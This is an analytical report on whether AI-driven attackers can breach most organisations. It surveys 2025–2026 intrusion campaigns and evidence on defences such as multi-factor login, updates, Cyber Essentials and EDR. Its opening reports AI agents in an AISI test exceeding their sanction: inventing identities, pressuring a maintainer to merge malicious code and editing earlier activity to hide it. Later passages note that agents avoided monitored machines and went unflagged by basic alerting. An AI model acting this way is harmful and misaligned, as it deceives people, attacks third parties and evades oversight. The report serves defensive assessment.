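Detailed records of failed attacks are rarer, but AISI's own accident in July produced one. AISI had given agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI has found no resulting harm.

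In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer still refused. A member of the public who received suspicious code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

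Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are not 19 independent failures. They also tested alert individuals rather than an organisation's network. Software maintainers are used to refusing code from strangers, but a busy accounts clerk may be easier to deceive. AISI itself says that several cases were close calls in which the outcome depended on human vigilance.

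AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of an alert about unusual traffic on 28 July, but the activity had begun three days earlier. On Hugging Face's network, agents took about half a day to gain administrator access.

### From state spies to amateurs

Deliberate attackers had been using AI agents since at least 2025. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Claude did most of the work, and the group succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic gave no exact count, but four successes, for example, would be a rate of about 13 percent.

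That is low for a state group, though its targets were probably stronger than average. The AI it used was also weaker than today's. For example, Claude sometimes reported credentials that did not work, so people had to check its results. The campaign is evidence that software could do most of the work of an intrusion in 2025, but not that software could breach most organisations.

A campaign that Amazon described in February 2026 more closely matches the claim. A Russian-speaking criminal with limited technical skill used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, a widely used make, in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The attacker exploited weak passwords on management pages that were open to the internet and did not require a second proof of identity, rather than flaws in the firewalls themselves. In several networks, the attacker also compromised the system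 that manages accounts.

According to Amazon, the same attacker mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest routes, and moved on when a victim had better defences. The number of firewalls that withstood the attack is unknown. The success rate would be one in ten if the attacker tried 6,000 firewalls, but one in a thousand if the total was 600,000. The campaign shows that an amateur with AI can breach many organisations, but it is weak evidence about whether an amateur can breach most of them.

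Attackers can now get complete agent systems for free. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes three attackers whose exposed servers the security company TrendAI examined. One of them used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source penetration-testing tool that had already been used in attacks on FortiGate devices. The tool divided an attack among 44 agents, with tasks ranging from finding weaknesses to stealing data and writing up the results.

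In a short period in October 2026, the system checked at least 19 identifiable organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan, and filed a report on each in the same format. TrendAI calls this "validation activity", which does not mean that the system breached all 19.

The other two attackers relied more on their own skill. One personally directed a 24-day campaign, using a language model to plan and to build tools. They broke into a mapping server that still had its default password, and stole land records, email and Windows credentials. The other, an experienced operator, ran at least six campaigns between January and October and used AI only to write tools and scripts. The most experienced of the three attackers automated the least, though three cases are too few to establish a pattern. TrendAI's researchers concluded that AI had given attackers a larger workforce, but that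 "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors".

### Two hundred targets in eleven days

The largest campaign that anyone has described in detail began on 17 October 2026. The American security company CrowdStrike attributes it to a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda (*VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign*, 2026). The group used ARTEX, another open-source penetration-testing system, with DeepSeek and a second commercial model. In 11 days it targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries.

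The server that controlled the agents intermittently exposed its files to outsiders, and CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' work from it, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). Unusually, investigators could therefore list the targets as well as the victims.

Even so, reports of the success rate differ widely. *ARTEX* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a successful break-in at nine organisations, or 4.5 percent of the 200 targets, and saw password guessing and scans for credentials at a dozen or more others. But CrowdStrike told Kapko (2026, *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*) that about 70 percent of the targets were either confirmed victims or showed evidence of a successful intrusion at "moderate confidence". The article's headline describes all 140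 of these targets as compromised.

The two figures are compatible because they require different evidence and probably different depths of access. An attacker who left a small control program on a web server had a foothold, but may not have returned to use it within 11 days. If CrowdStrike is certain only about the nine, at least 92 of the other 131 suspected intrusions must be genuine for the group to have breached more than half of its 200 targets. That is quite possible, but CrowdStrike hasn't published enough to check it. Bot Mutiny notes that neither CrowdStrike nor the news report it relied on cites confirmation from a victim or a government.

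The known victims included government ministries, not just small firms with nobody in charge of security. CrowdStrike found extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, a likely one at a third country's, and a breach of an interior ministry in the Middle East. The targets also included 19 American organisations in fields such as defence, nuclear power, semiconductors and finance. Because spies choose targets for the information they hold, a high success rate here would be stronger evidence of general vulnerability than the same rate in a criminal campaign that picks weak-looking targets. This would not hold if the group started with a longer list and dropped the targets with no obvious way in.

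Vapor Panda has been active since 2021 and, as a group, is surely more capable than one competent professional, but it spent very little human effort on each target. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes one human operator directing a hierarchy of agents. If that person worked ten hours a day, they spent an average of about 33 minutes on each of the 200 targets, whereas RAND's tier 2 attacker can spend several weeks on one.

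The agents compensated by working fast. A CrowdStrike executive told Kapko that a human intruder typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while activity with ARTEX could exceed 1,500. In one intrusion, the agents processed about 1.4 billion input tokens for planning alone, according to Trent. That would have cost about $17 at the rate AISI paid to run DeepSeek V4-Pro on its ranges, although Vapor Panda's second model may have been more expensive.

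Trent also reports that the agents switched to another route when something blocked them, and deliberately avoided machines protected by EDR. This suggests that EDR protected the machines it was installed on. It may have protected the organisations less, because an organisation with EDR on 95 percent of its machines still has 5 percent on which the agents can operate.

CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes a campaign in which an unidentified attacker stole data from financial institutions. CrowdStrike sells endpoint security software and has an interest in making such campaigns sound alarming. But Google and its subsidiary Mandiant also identified attackers using ARTEX and similar systems in later cases, dating from late August, according to EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions*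 (2026).

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, the day CrowdStrike published its report on Vapor Panda, hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, in what may be the largest financial theft ever. The theft is poor evidence that software can replace a skilled attacker, although news coverage often lists it among that month's AI-driven attacks.

The operation had begun in June, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). The hackers used a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to compromise two software engineers' computers, and then used a third engineer's computer to take the money. Binance detected the theft and tried to lock down its systems, but the hackers were still removing funds nearly four hours after they had started.

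*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the hackers used an internal Binance AI tool and a tampered developer tool, so the AI involved was partly the victim's own. The FBI blamed a North Korean group. The operation lasted almost five months and deceived carefully chosen employees, which puts it in one of RAND's upper tiers. Binance also had stronger reasons to invest in security than nearly any other company.

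The theft shows that patient professionals can defeat a rich and strongly motivated defender, which few people doubted. It also shows that intruders can attack a company partly through its own AI tools.

### Setting breaches against attempts

In November 2026, Switzerland reported its first confirmed attacks by AI agents. The Swiss National Cyber Security Centre said in its advisory *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* that every attack it knew of had succeeded. The agents had exploited default or easily guessed passwords and known flaws in internet-facing systems.

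Two days later the agency's director gave slightly different numbers, saying that attackers using AI agents had targeted five organisations and breached four (Constantin, 2026, *Swiss cyber chief*). Three of the five operated critical infrastructure, such as power, water or telecoms, and the attackers breached two of those three. None of the attacks caused a major outage.

These were almost certainly not all the attempts in Switzerland, so the 80 percent success rate doesn't strongly support the claim. An organisation that blocks a password-guessing program has little reason to report the attempt and usually can't tell whether an AI agent was behind it. Nearly every published case has the same problem, for different reasons.

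| Case | Targets | Known breaches | Main problem with the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research model | About 9,000 | 1 | Brief scan; the model needed only one victim |
| State spying campaign, 2025 | About 30 | "A small number" | No exact count |
| FortiGate campaign, early 2026 | Unknown | More than 600 devices | No count of failures |
| CyberStrikeAI, October 2026 | At least 19 | Not published | Checks for weaknesses, not completed attacks |
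| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | More than 200 | 9 with confirmed later activity; about 140 including moderate-confidence cases | Depends on the evidence required |
| Swiss cases, November 2026 | 5 | 4 | Victims rarely notice or report failed attempts |

Vapor Panda's campaign gives the best estimate of a success rate because its list of targets includes organisations that may have resisted. Taken at face value, the data put the rate of gaining a foothold at between 4.5 and 70 percent over 11 days. The upper figure would support the claim in its broad sense for large organisations. The lower figure is a minimum, since it counts only intrusions that left clear evidence of further activity, and it is still high for an attacker who could repeat the campaign every fortnight.

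None of these cases supports a comparable figure for full takeover. They also provide little evidence about very small firms, although the Swiss victims included some small and medium-sized companies.

### The October surge

In September 2026, nobody had observed a rise in attacks to match the large number of newly discovered flaws. But in October, Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) reported a Reuters survey of 16 companies that investigate breaches, supply technology or sell insurance. Most reported sharp increases in attacks, many of them between 30 and 100 percent.

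Some incident response firms had no capacity left. Guy Segal, who runs the Israeli company Sygnia, said it had turned away as many victims on 29 October alone as in the first half of the year. EconoTimes reported that executives at Mandiant, CrowdStrike and Kroll had told NBC News that some organisations could not get emergency help, though NBC did not say how many.

| Company | What it counted | Change in October 2026 |
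|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint | Regular customers' calls for response teams | Fivefold increase |
| Wiz | Requests to investigate suspected breaches | Threefold increase (period not given) |
| Sygnia | Cyberattacks | Three times October 2025 |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than double its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents | Up 72% on a year earlier |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | Incidents or critical cases | Up about two-thirds |
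| LevelBlue | Incidents | Up 60% on a year earlier |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | Up 41% on a year earlier; severe cases level |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | Up 27% on a year earlier |
| Sophos, Huntress | Incidents | Flat on a year earlier |

Requests for help rose more than most counts of incidents, which may be partly because some victims were counted more than once. If every victim has to call three companies before one accepts the case, requests triple even if the number of breaches stays the same. Frightened customers may also ask for help with problems they would once have ignored. Counts of completed cases understate the increase, because they leave out victims turned away by companies whose investigators are all busy. The true increase in breaches was probably between the increase in requests and the increase in completed cases.

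It is less clear how much of the increase came from AI agents. CrowdStrike told Kapko that it had seen roughly 45 attacks by agents in September and 126 in October, with a day left in the month. The count nearly tripled, but we can't tell what share of the surge agents caused without CrowdStrike's total number of incidents. EconoTimes points out that the reports of overloaded responders don't establish that AI is the reason.

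AI could also have contributed without running any attack. On 21 October, European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find long-hidden flaws in PHP, a programming language used by much of the web. Criminals can exploit a newly published flaw with ordinary tools. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham said an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had used AI, but that could mean anything from a better-written email to an agent that ran the whole intrusion.

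Some companies were overwhelmed, but others saw little change. Rapid7's Christiaan Beek said that lower-level intrusions were spiking while the number of severe incidents stayed level. People who expect real-world defences to hold had predicted this pattern, in which more attackers get a foothold but no more of them reach anything important. The increase Rapid7 saw had also built up over a year, with no sudden jump in October.

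Huntress sells mainly to small and medium-sized businesses, so its flat count suggests that the surge had not reached most of them by the end of October. This weighs somewhat against the view that cheap automation would quickly expose small firms, although criminals may have started with victims who could pay more. Sophos' count was also flat, but its billable hours rose 23 percent, which could mean that the average case had become more complicated.

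We can't tell from a single month of increases whether attackers made more attempts or succeeded more often. In Vapor Panda's 11 days, one operator apparently handled more than 200 targets, which suggests that the number of attempts can grow very quickly.

Criminals seem to have had trouble keeping up as well. Segal told Reuters that a ransomware gang had breached an American company, which agreed to pay. When the company tried to send the money, the gang replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently."

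## Whether detection and basic precautions stop such attackers

Breached companies often own more security products than other companies because many buy them after the breach, which makes it hard to tell what separates organisations that keep attackers out from those that don't. Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, matched 102 American organisations that disclosed a ransomware attack in 2019 or 2020 with 102 others of similar size and industry. In 2018, before the attacks, the future victims averaged 2.43 security products and the others 2.46. By 2022, the victims averaged 6.51 and the others 5.11.

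The 2018 figures are evidence against the idea that owning more security products keeps attackers out. Future victims also covered as many of five basic security functions, such as detection and recovery, as the other firms did. The data rule out an average difference of more than about a quarter of one function. But they record only what a firm owned, not whether anyone had configured it properly or installed it on every machine. Some of the comparison firms may also have suffered attacks that they didn't disclose.

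Gandal, Moore and colleagues tried to address the problem of timing in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*. They used a compulsory Israeli survey from 2020–21 to study 993 firms that knew about a government security directive issued in 2017. In the raw data, firms with more precautions reported more incidents. The researchers then used full implementation of the directive as a sign that a firm had taken its precautions before the year covered by the survey.

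Firms that had fully implemented the directive used an average of 15.8 of 20 listed precautions, and 42 percent of them had to handle an incident. The rest used an average of 14.7, and 49 percent had to handle one. If the extra 1.1 precautions caused the whole difference of 7 percentage points, each precaution would have reduced the share of firms with an incident by about 6 points.

The full analysis also accounts for firm size, industry and online activity. It estimates that six basic precautions reduce the chance of an incident from 80 to 42 percent for the most exposed large firms. These precautions are strong passwords, regular updates, two-factor login, malware detection, encryption, and software that its maker still supports.

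This estimate assumes that the directive affected incidents only through the precautions counted. Firms that fully follow a government document of more than 140 pages are probably better run in other ways, which would make the precautions look more effective than they are. The survey also counted attacks that staff had stopped as incidents, and only about a tenth of the firms with an incident reported any harm. The study is good evidence that precautions help, but it doesn't measure how often they prevent a breach.

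### A second proof of identity

Multi-factor login has the largest measured effect. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied accounts that organisations had set up with Microsoft's login service, using data from April to September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample of accounts with suspicious activity. The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, used these reviews to estimate that about 1 percent of all accounts without multi-factor login were hijacked, compared with 0.0079 percent of those with it, a reduction of 99.2 percent.

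Organisations that turn on multi-factor login may also have stronger passwords and more careful staff, which could explain part of the reduction. A smaller analysis in the same study is less affected by this problem, because the attackers already had the password. Among 7,861 protected accounts where an attacker tried to use a leaked password, multi-factor login stopped 98.6 percent of the attacks. Text-message codes failed in 1.66 percent of cases, and Microsoft's own app failed in just under 1 percent.

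These rates are for single accounts, but an organisation has many. If each account's risk were independent, the chance of attackers hijacking at least one in those five months would be as follows.

| Accounts in the organisation | None protected | 95% protected | All protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 64% | 6% | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 44% | 8% |

The figures for unprotected organisations are probably too high, because hijackings are concentrated in careless organisations. In the British government's survey, only 1 percent of businesses reported outsiders gaining access to their files or networks in a year. But the table shows why a large organisation benefits much less from protecting its accounts if it leaves out a few. With 1,000 accounts, 50 unprotected ones raise the risk from 8 to 44 percent.

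Multi-factor login also works less well against attackers who put in more effort. In a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts, cited by Meyer and colleagues, extra login checks stopped all automated attacks, 96 percent of bulk phishing and 76 percent of targeted attacks. If 24 percent of targeted attacks get through, an attacker who tries five employees has a 75 percent chance of hijacking at least one account, assuming the attempts are independent. The Coast Guard's testers got around multi-factor login at roughly half of the organisations that had it.

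Criminals have adapted by telephoning help desks and persuading staff to let them in. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that 11 percent of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 began with such voice phishing. Another 32 percent began with attackers exploiting a software flaw, which often doesn't require logging in.

### How much prompt updates help

Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022), in *Software Updates Strategies*, collected public records of 350 campaigns by 86 groups, many of them linked to states, between 2008 and 2020. They worked out how companies with different update habits would have fared, for five common Windows programs, including Microsoft Office and Acrobat Reader. Compared with a company that installed each update immediately, the odds of a breach were 4.9 times as high for one that waited a month and 9.1 times as high for one that waited three months.

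Between 14 and 33 percent of the attacks would have succeeded even against the company that updated immediately. If its risk was 14 percent, those odds imply a risk of about 44 percent for a company that waited a month and 60 percent for one that waited three months. The typical organisation falls between these two cases, since Verizon found that the median time to fix a known exploited vulnerability on all affected systems was 43 days.

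These groups were more capable than the attacker in the claim, yet most of their campaigns used publicly known flaws. A company that installed only the updates that fixed such flaws would have made 12 percent of all possible updates, and its odds of being compromised would not have differed significantly from those of a company that installed every update. That is encouraging for a small IT department, although the study covers only attacks through these five programs, one of which, Flash Player, has since been discontinued.

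Updates can't stop attacks that happen before a fix is released. Mandiant estimates that attackers in 2025 exploited flaws an average of seven days before a fix was available, according to Kutscher. A few flaws that attackers had used secretly for months could produce that average even if most attacks came after the fix.

### What a British certificate is worth

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, launched in 2014, certifies organisations that have firewalls, secure settings, restricted user access, malware protection and prompt security updates. Officials chose these five controls after investigating attacks on several large organisations. Anne W, in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, recalls that the attackers were capable but did not use cutting-edge techniques, and that one or more of the five controls would have stopped the attacks. According to the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure*, the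 scheme is meant to stop an attack from the internet "using publicly known tools", which is close to what a moderately skilled attacker would do.

The best-known evidence for the scheme is that certified organisations are 92 percent less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. The figure comes from the company that provides the free insurance bundled with the certificate, and Anne W mentions no adjustment for other differences between the two groups. If certified organisations would have made only a quarter as many claims as the others even without the controls, then the controls reduced claims by 68 percent, not 92 (1 − 0.08 ÷ 0.25). Some certified firms may also fail to claim because they forget they have the free policy.

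Certified organisations seem to have been better run to begin with. In surveys in late 2023 for the UK government's impact evaluation, they rated how fully they would have adopted each control without the scheme, and the averages ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. They may have overrated themselves, but if they were even roughly right, the certificate is mainly a sign of good security and caused little of the difference in claims. The controls could still work, because these organisations would have had most of them anyway.

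Technical tests avoid this problem by checking the controls against specific flaws. The evaluation describes a 2015 study of 200 flaws that attackers could exploit from the internet. The controls dealt with 99 percent of them, compared with none when the controls were absent. In a 2019 study of 20 small and medium-sized firms, researchers found 137 flaws that affected at least one firm. The controls fully dealt with 69 percent, partly dealt with 29 percent and did not address 1.5 percent (about two flaws).

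An attacker may need only one of those two flaws, or one of the 40 or so that the controls partly covered. But the attacker has to find a firm that has the flaw, and flaws differ in how much access they give. The tests therefore suggest that the controls greatly reduce the risk from ordinary internet attacks, but they don't show that a certified firm could withstand one professional attacking it for several weeks.

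### Minutes to spread, days to notice

When precautions fail, an organisation has to notice the intruder in time. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first system they accessed to another, down from about 48 minutes the year before. The fastest took 27 seconds. The figures cover intrusions that CrowdStrike observed, and the average excludes intruders who never reached a second system, including any whom defenders stopped first.

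In the targeted attacks that Mandiant's consultants investigated in 2025, the median dwell time, from entry to discovery, was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024 (*M-Trends 2026 Report*, 2026). For spying it was 122 days. Organisations that remove an intruder within minutes are unlikely to hire consultants, so the quickest detections are mostly missing from these figures.

The figures of 14 days and 29 minutes both come mainly from intrusions in which the defenders had already missed their first chance, so they can't be used to work out how often defenders stop an intruder early. Although the first is nearly 700 times the second, it doesn't follow that defenders almost always act too late. Dwell time can also make defences seem to have improved when they haven't, because a ransomware gang that works faster sends its demand sooner, which shortens the dwell time.

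How victims found out is more informative.

| Who discovered the intrusion | All Mandiant cases | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | 52% | 41% |
| An outside party | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker told them | 14% | 44% |

Organisations now find a larger share of intrusions themselves than in 2024, when they found only 43 percent. CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026) reports a median dwell time of 9 days when the organisation found the intruder and 25 when an outsider reported it. Nine days is still more than enough time for a moderately skilled attacker to take over many networks.

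Interrupting an intruder within half an hour requires a person or automated system that is ready to act at any time. A team that works 40 hours a week is absent for 76 percent of the week, and attackers can choose when to start. AI agents make delays more harmful. At the rates CrowdStrike gave, a human intruder enters about 19 commands in 29 minutes, while agents using ARTEX enter about 725.

Criminals who specialise in breaking in also now hand their access to ransomware gangs and others much faster. Mandiant found that the median handover time fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, largely because the criminals who break in now install the next group's tools during the break-in. An alert about a minor infection may therefore be the last warning before a ransomware attack.

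Like Vapor Panda's agents, other intruders have avoided machines that run EDR. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, describes a CrowdStrike case in which intruders worked for three hours and touched only one monitored machine. In another case, attackers spread ransomware from an unpatched webcam. Mandiant found one back door, BRICKSTORM, on network equipment that can't run EDR. Intrusions involving it lasted an average of 393 days, but many organisations keep logs for only 90 days.

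### AI in defenders' hands

Defenders can use AI agents to look for their own weaknesses before an attacker does. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI staff spent two weeks attacking a test copy of the institute's cloud research platform, assuming that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access. One model found a five-step way to reach other users' data for less than £150. AISI's engineers said that routine checks would have been unlikely to find it.

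The test copy had the same detection systems as the real platform. A basic commercial alerting system didn't flag any of the agents' activity as a security event. A more advanced monitoring system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to use other credentials. With only the basic system, the agents would have gone unnoticed however many steps the attack took. AISI probably understands AI attackers better than almost any other organisation, so the basic system's failure there makes it harder to believe that an ordinary company with a similar product would notice an agent.

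In a pilot that ran for about a month in 2026, the UK Government found 407 weaknesses in the public code of nine government organisations. The models cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding. One of the most serious weaknesses let an outsider run code by posting a comment. Staff fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407. Some findings were already known, and skilled people took far longer to check the findings than the models took to generate them. AISI had the same trouble with reviewing source code, which was the easiest method to start but took the most human time because it produced so many exaggerated reports.

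These organisations could repair their own systems, but progress can be much slower when whoever finds a flaw has to rely on somebody else to fix it. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed, or about 4 percent, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Some of the rest may be recent reports that maintainers will soon deal with, but even after a fix is published, every organisation that uses the software still has to install it.

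A secret, unfixed flaw is not much use to attackers unless they find it themselves, which they may do because they have similar models. If a model can find a flaw for £32 and a volunteer maintainer needs a weekend to fix it, cheaper searching helps attackers more than defenders until repairs speed up too.

A contest between AI agents also shows that fixing a flaw is much harder when services must keep running. In *Cybersecurity AI*, two teams of agents attacked each other's machines and defended their own in 23 matches of 15 minutes each. Of the 46 defending agents, 25 fixed at least one flaw, while only 13 of the 46 attacking agents broke in. But only 11 defenders fixed a flaw and kept their services fully available, and only 7 of those also avoided a break-in. Under these stricter requirements, the study found no significant difference between the success rates of attackers and defenders.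 The agents used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, so both sides would do better today.

Automated response may be more useful than either people or AI agents in the first half hour. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) let AI agents choose settings for Microsoft's EDR on a laboratory network of eight machines, then attacked it with an automated penetration-testing product. Across all runs, the agents' settings accounted for less than 2 percent of recorded blocks, and Microsoft's own automatic response accounted for nearly all the rest. The logs undercount blocks by some of the settings, but probably not by enough to explain the difference.

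In early trials, commercial security software automatically isolated machines and shut down accounts so effectively that the attacker achieved almost nothing in several consecutive runs. This is some of the best evidence that such software can stop an automated attacker without human help. However, alerts had built up from earlier attacks and made the software more sensitive, and the researchers had to clear them to continue. The software would not have this added sensitivity at a company facing its first attack.

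The EDR software also responded inconsistently. With the same settings, it blocked nearly nine times as many actions in one test as it had in a test two days earlier. After later attacks, it restricted essentially one account but not the others the attacker was using. Prinos and Brush work for Horizon3.ai, which sells the attacking product, so the company gains little from showing that EDR works well. The network was also deliberately vulnerable, so it is hard to say how often the same software would protect a real company.

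Even with better software, people still have to sort through alerts. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study of security teams that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which only 0.01 percent, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, came from real attacks. Unlike a large bank, a manufacturer with three IT staff can't pay people to look for them.

### Who has these defences

Larger British businesses are much more likely to have the basic precautions. The UK government's evaluation gives 2023 figures for Cyber Essentials certification and for businesses that said they had all five of the scheme's controls, with or without a certificate.

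| Employees | Certified | Say they have all five controls |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 0.2% | Not given |
| 10–49 | 3.8% | Not given |
| 50–249 | 12.6% | 42% |
| 250 or more | 30.8% | 61% |
| All businesses | Under 1% | 20% |

The last column probably overstates protection, since nobody checked the answers. Even so, 58 percent of medium-sized businesses and 39 percent of large ones did not report having all five controls. A business that lacks one of the five won't necessarily be breached, but the tests of the full set don't apply to it.

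Similarly, Hajizada and colleagues found that nearly every American business site in their 2022 database had a product for at least one of the five basic security functions, but only 2 percent had products for all five. The database may have missed some products, and software bought centrally may not be recorded at every site that uses it.

Differences between sectors are harder to measure. The evaluation lists the public sector, charities and critical infrastructure, in that order, as the sectors that have adopted Cyber Essentials most. In America, only about 37 percent of the maritime organisations that the Coast Guard assessed in 2024 had multi-factor login. The Israeli survey, the strongest study of precautions, left out health, education, finance and agriculture because other bodies regulate their security.

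Very small firms could meet the conditions most easily. A six-person accountancy firm that keeps everything in well-run online services can protect every account with multi-factor login and let its laptops update themselves. It would have few machines to keep track of and little network to monitor. This should stop most attacks that rely on leaked passwords or old software flaws, although a convincing phone call might still let an attacker in. But most small firms haven't done this, since only a fifth of all businesses say they have the five controls, and the great majority of businesses are very small.

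Medium-sized organisations are in the worst position because they have a real internal network with old equipment, but often nobody on duty at night. Those that pay an outside company to watch their systems around the clock come closer to meeting the conditions, provided that company can see every machine and may disconnect one without asking first.

Large organisations can afford constant monitoring, and most say they have the basic controls, but they struggle to cover all of their thousands of accounts and machines. One large British business told the evaluators that it had 500 or 600 end-of-life machines that nobody would have been watching if Cyber Essentials hadn't drawn attention to them.
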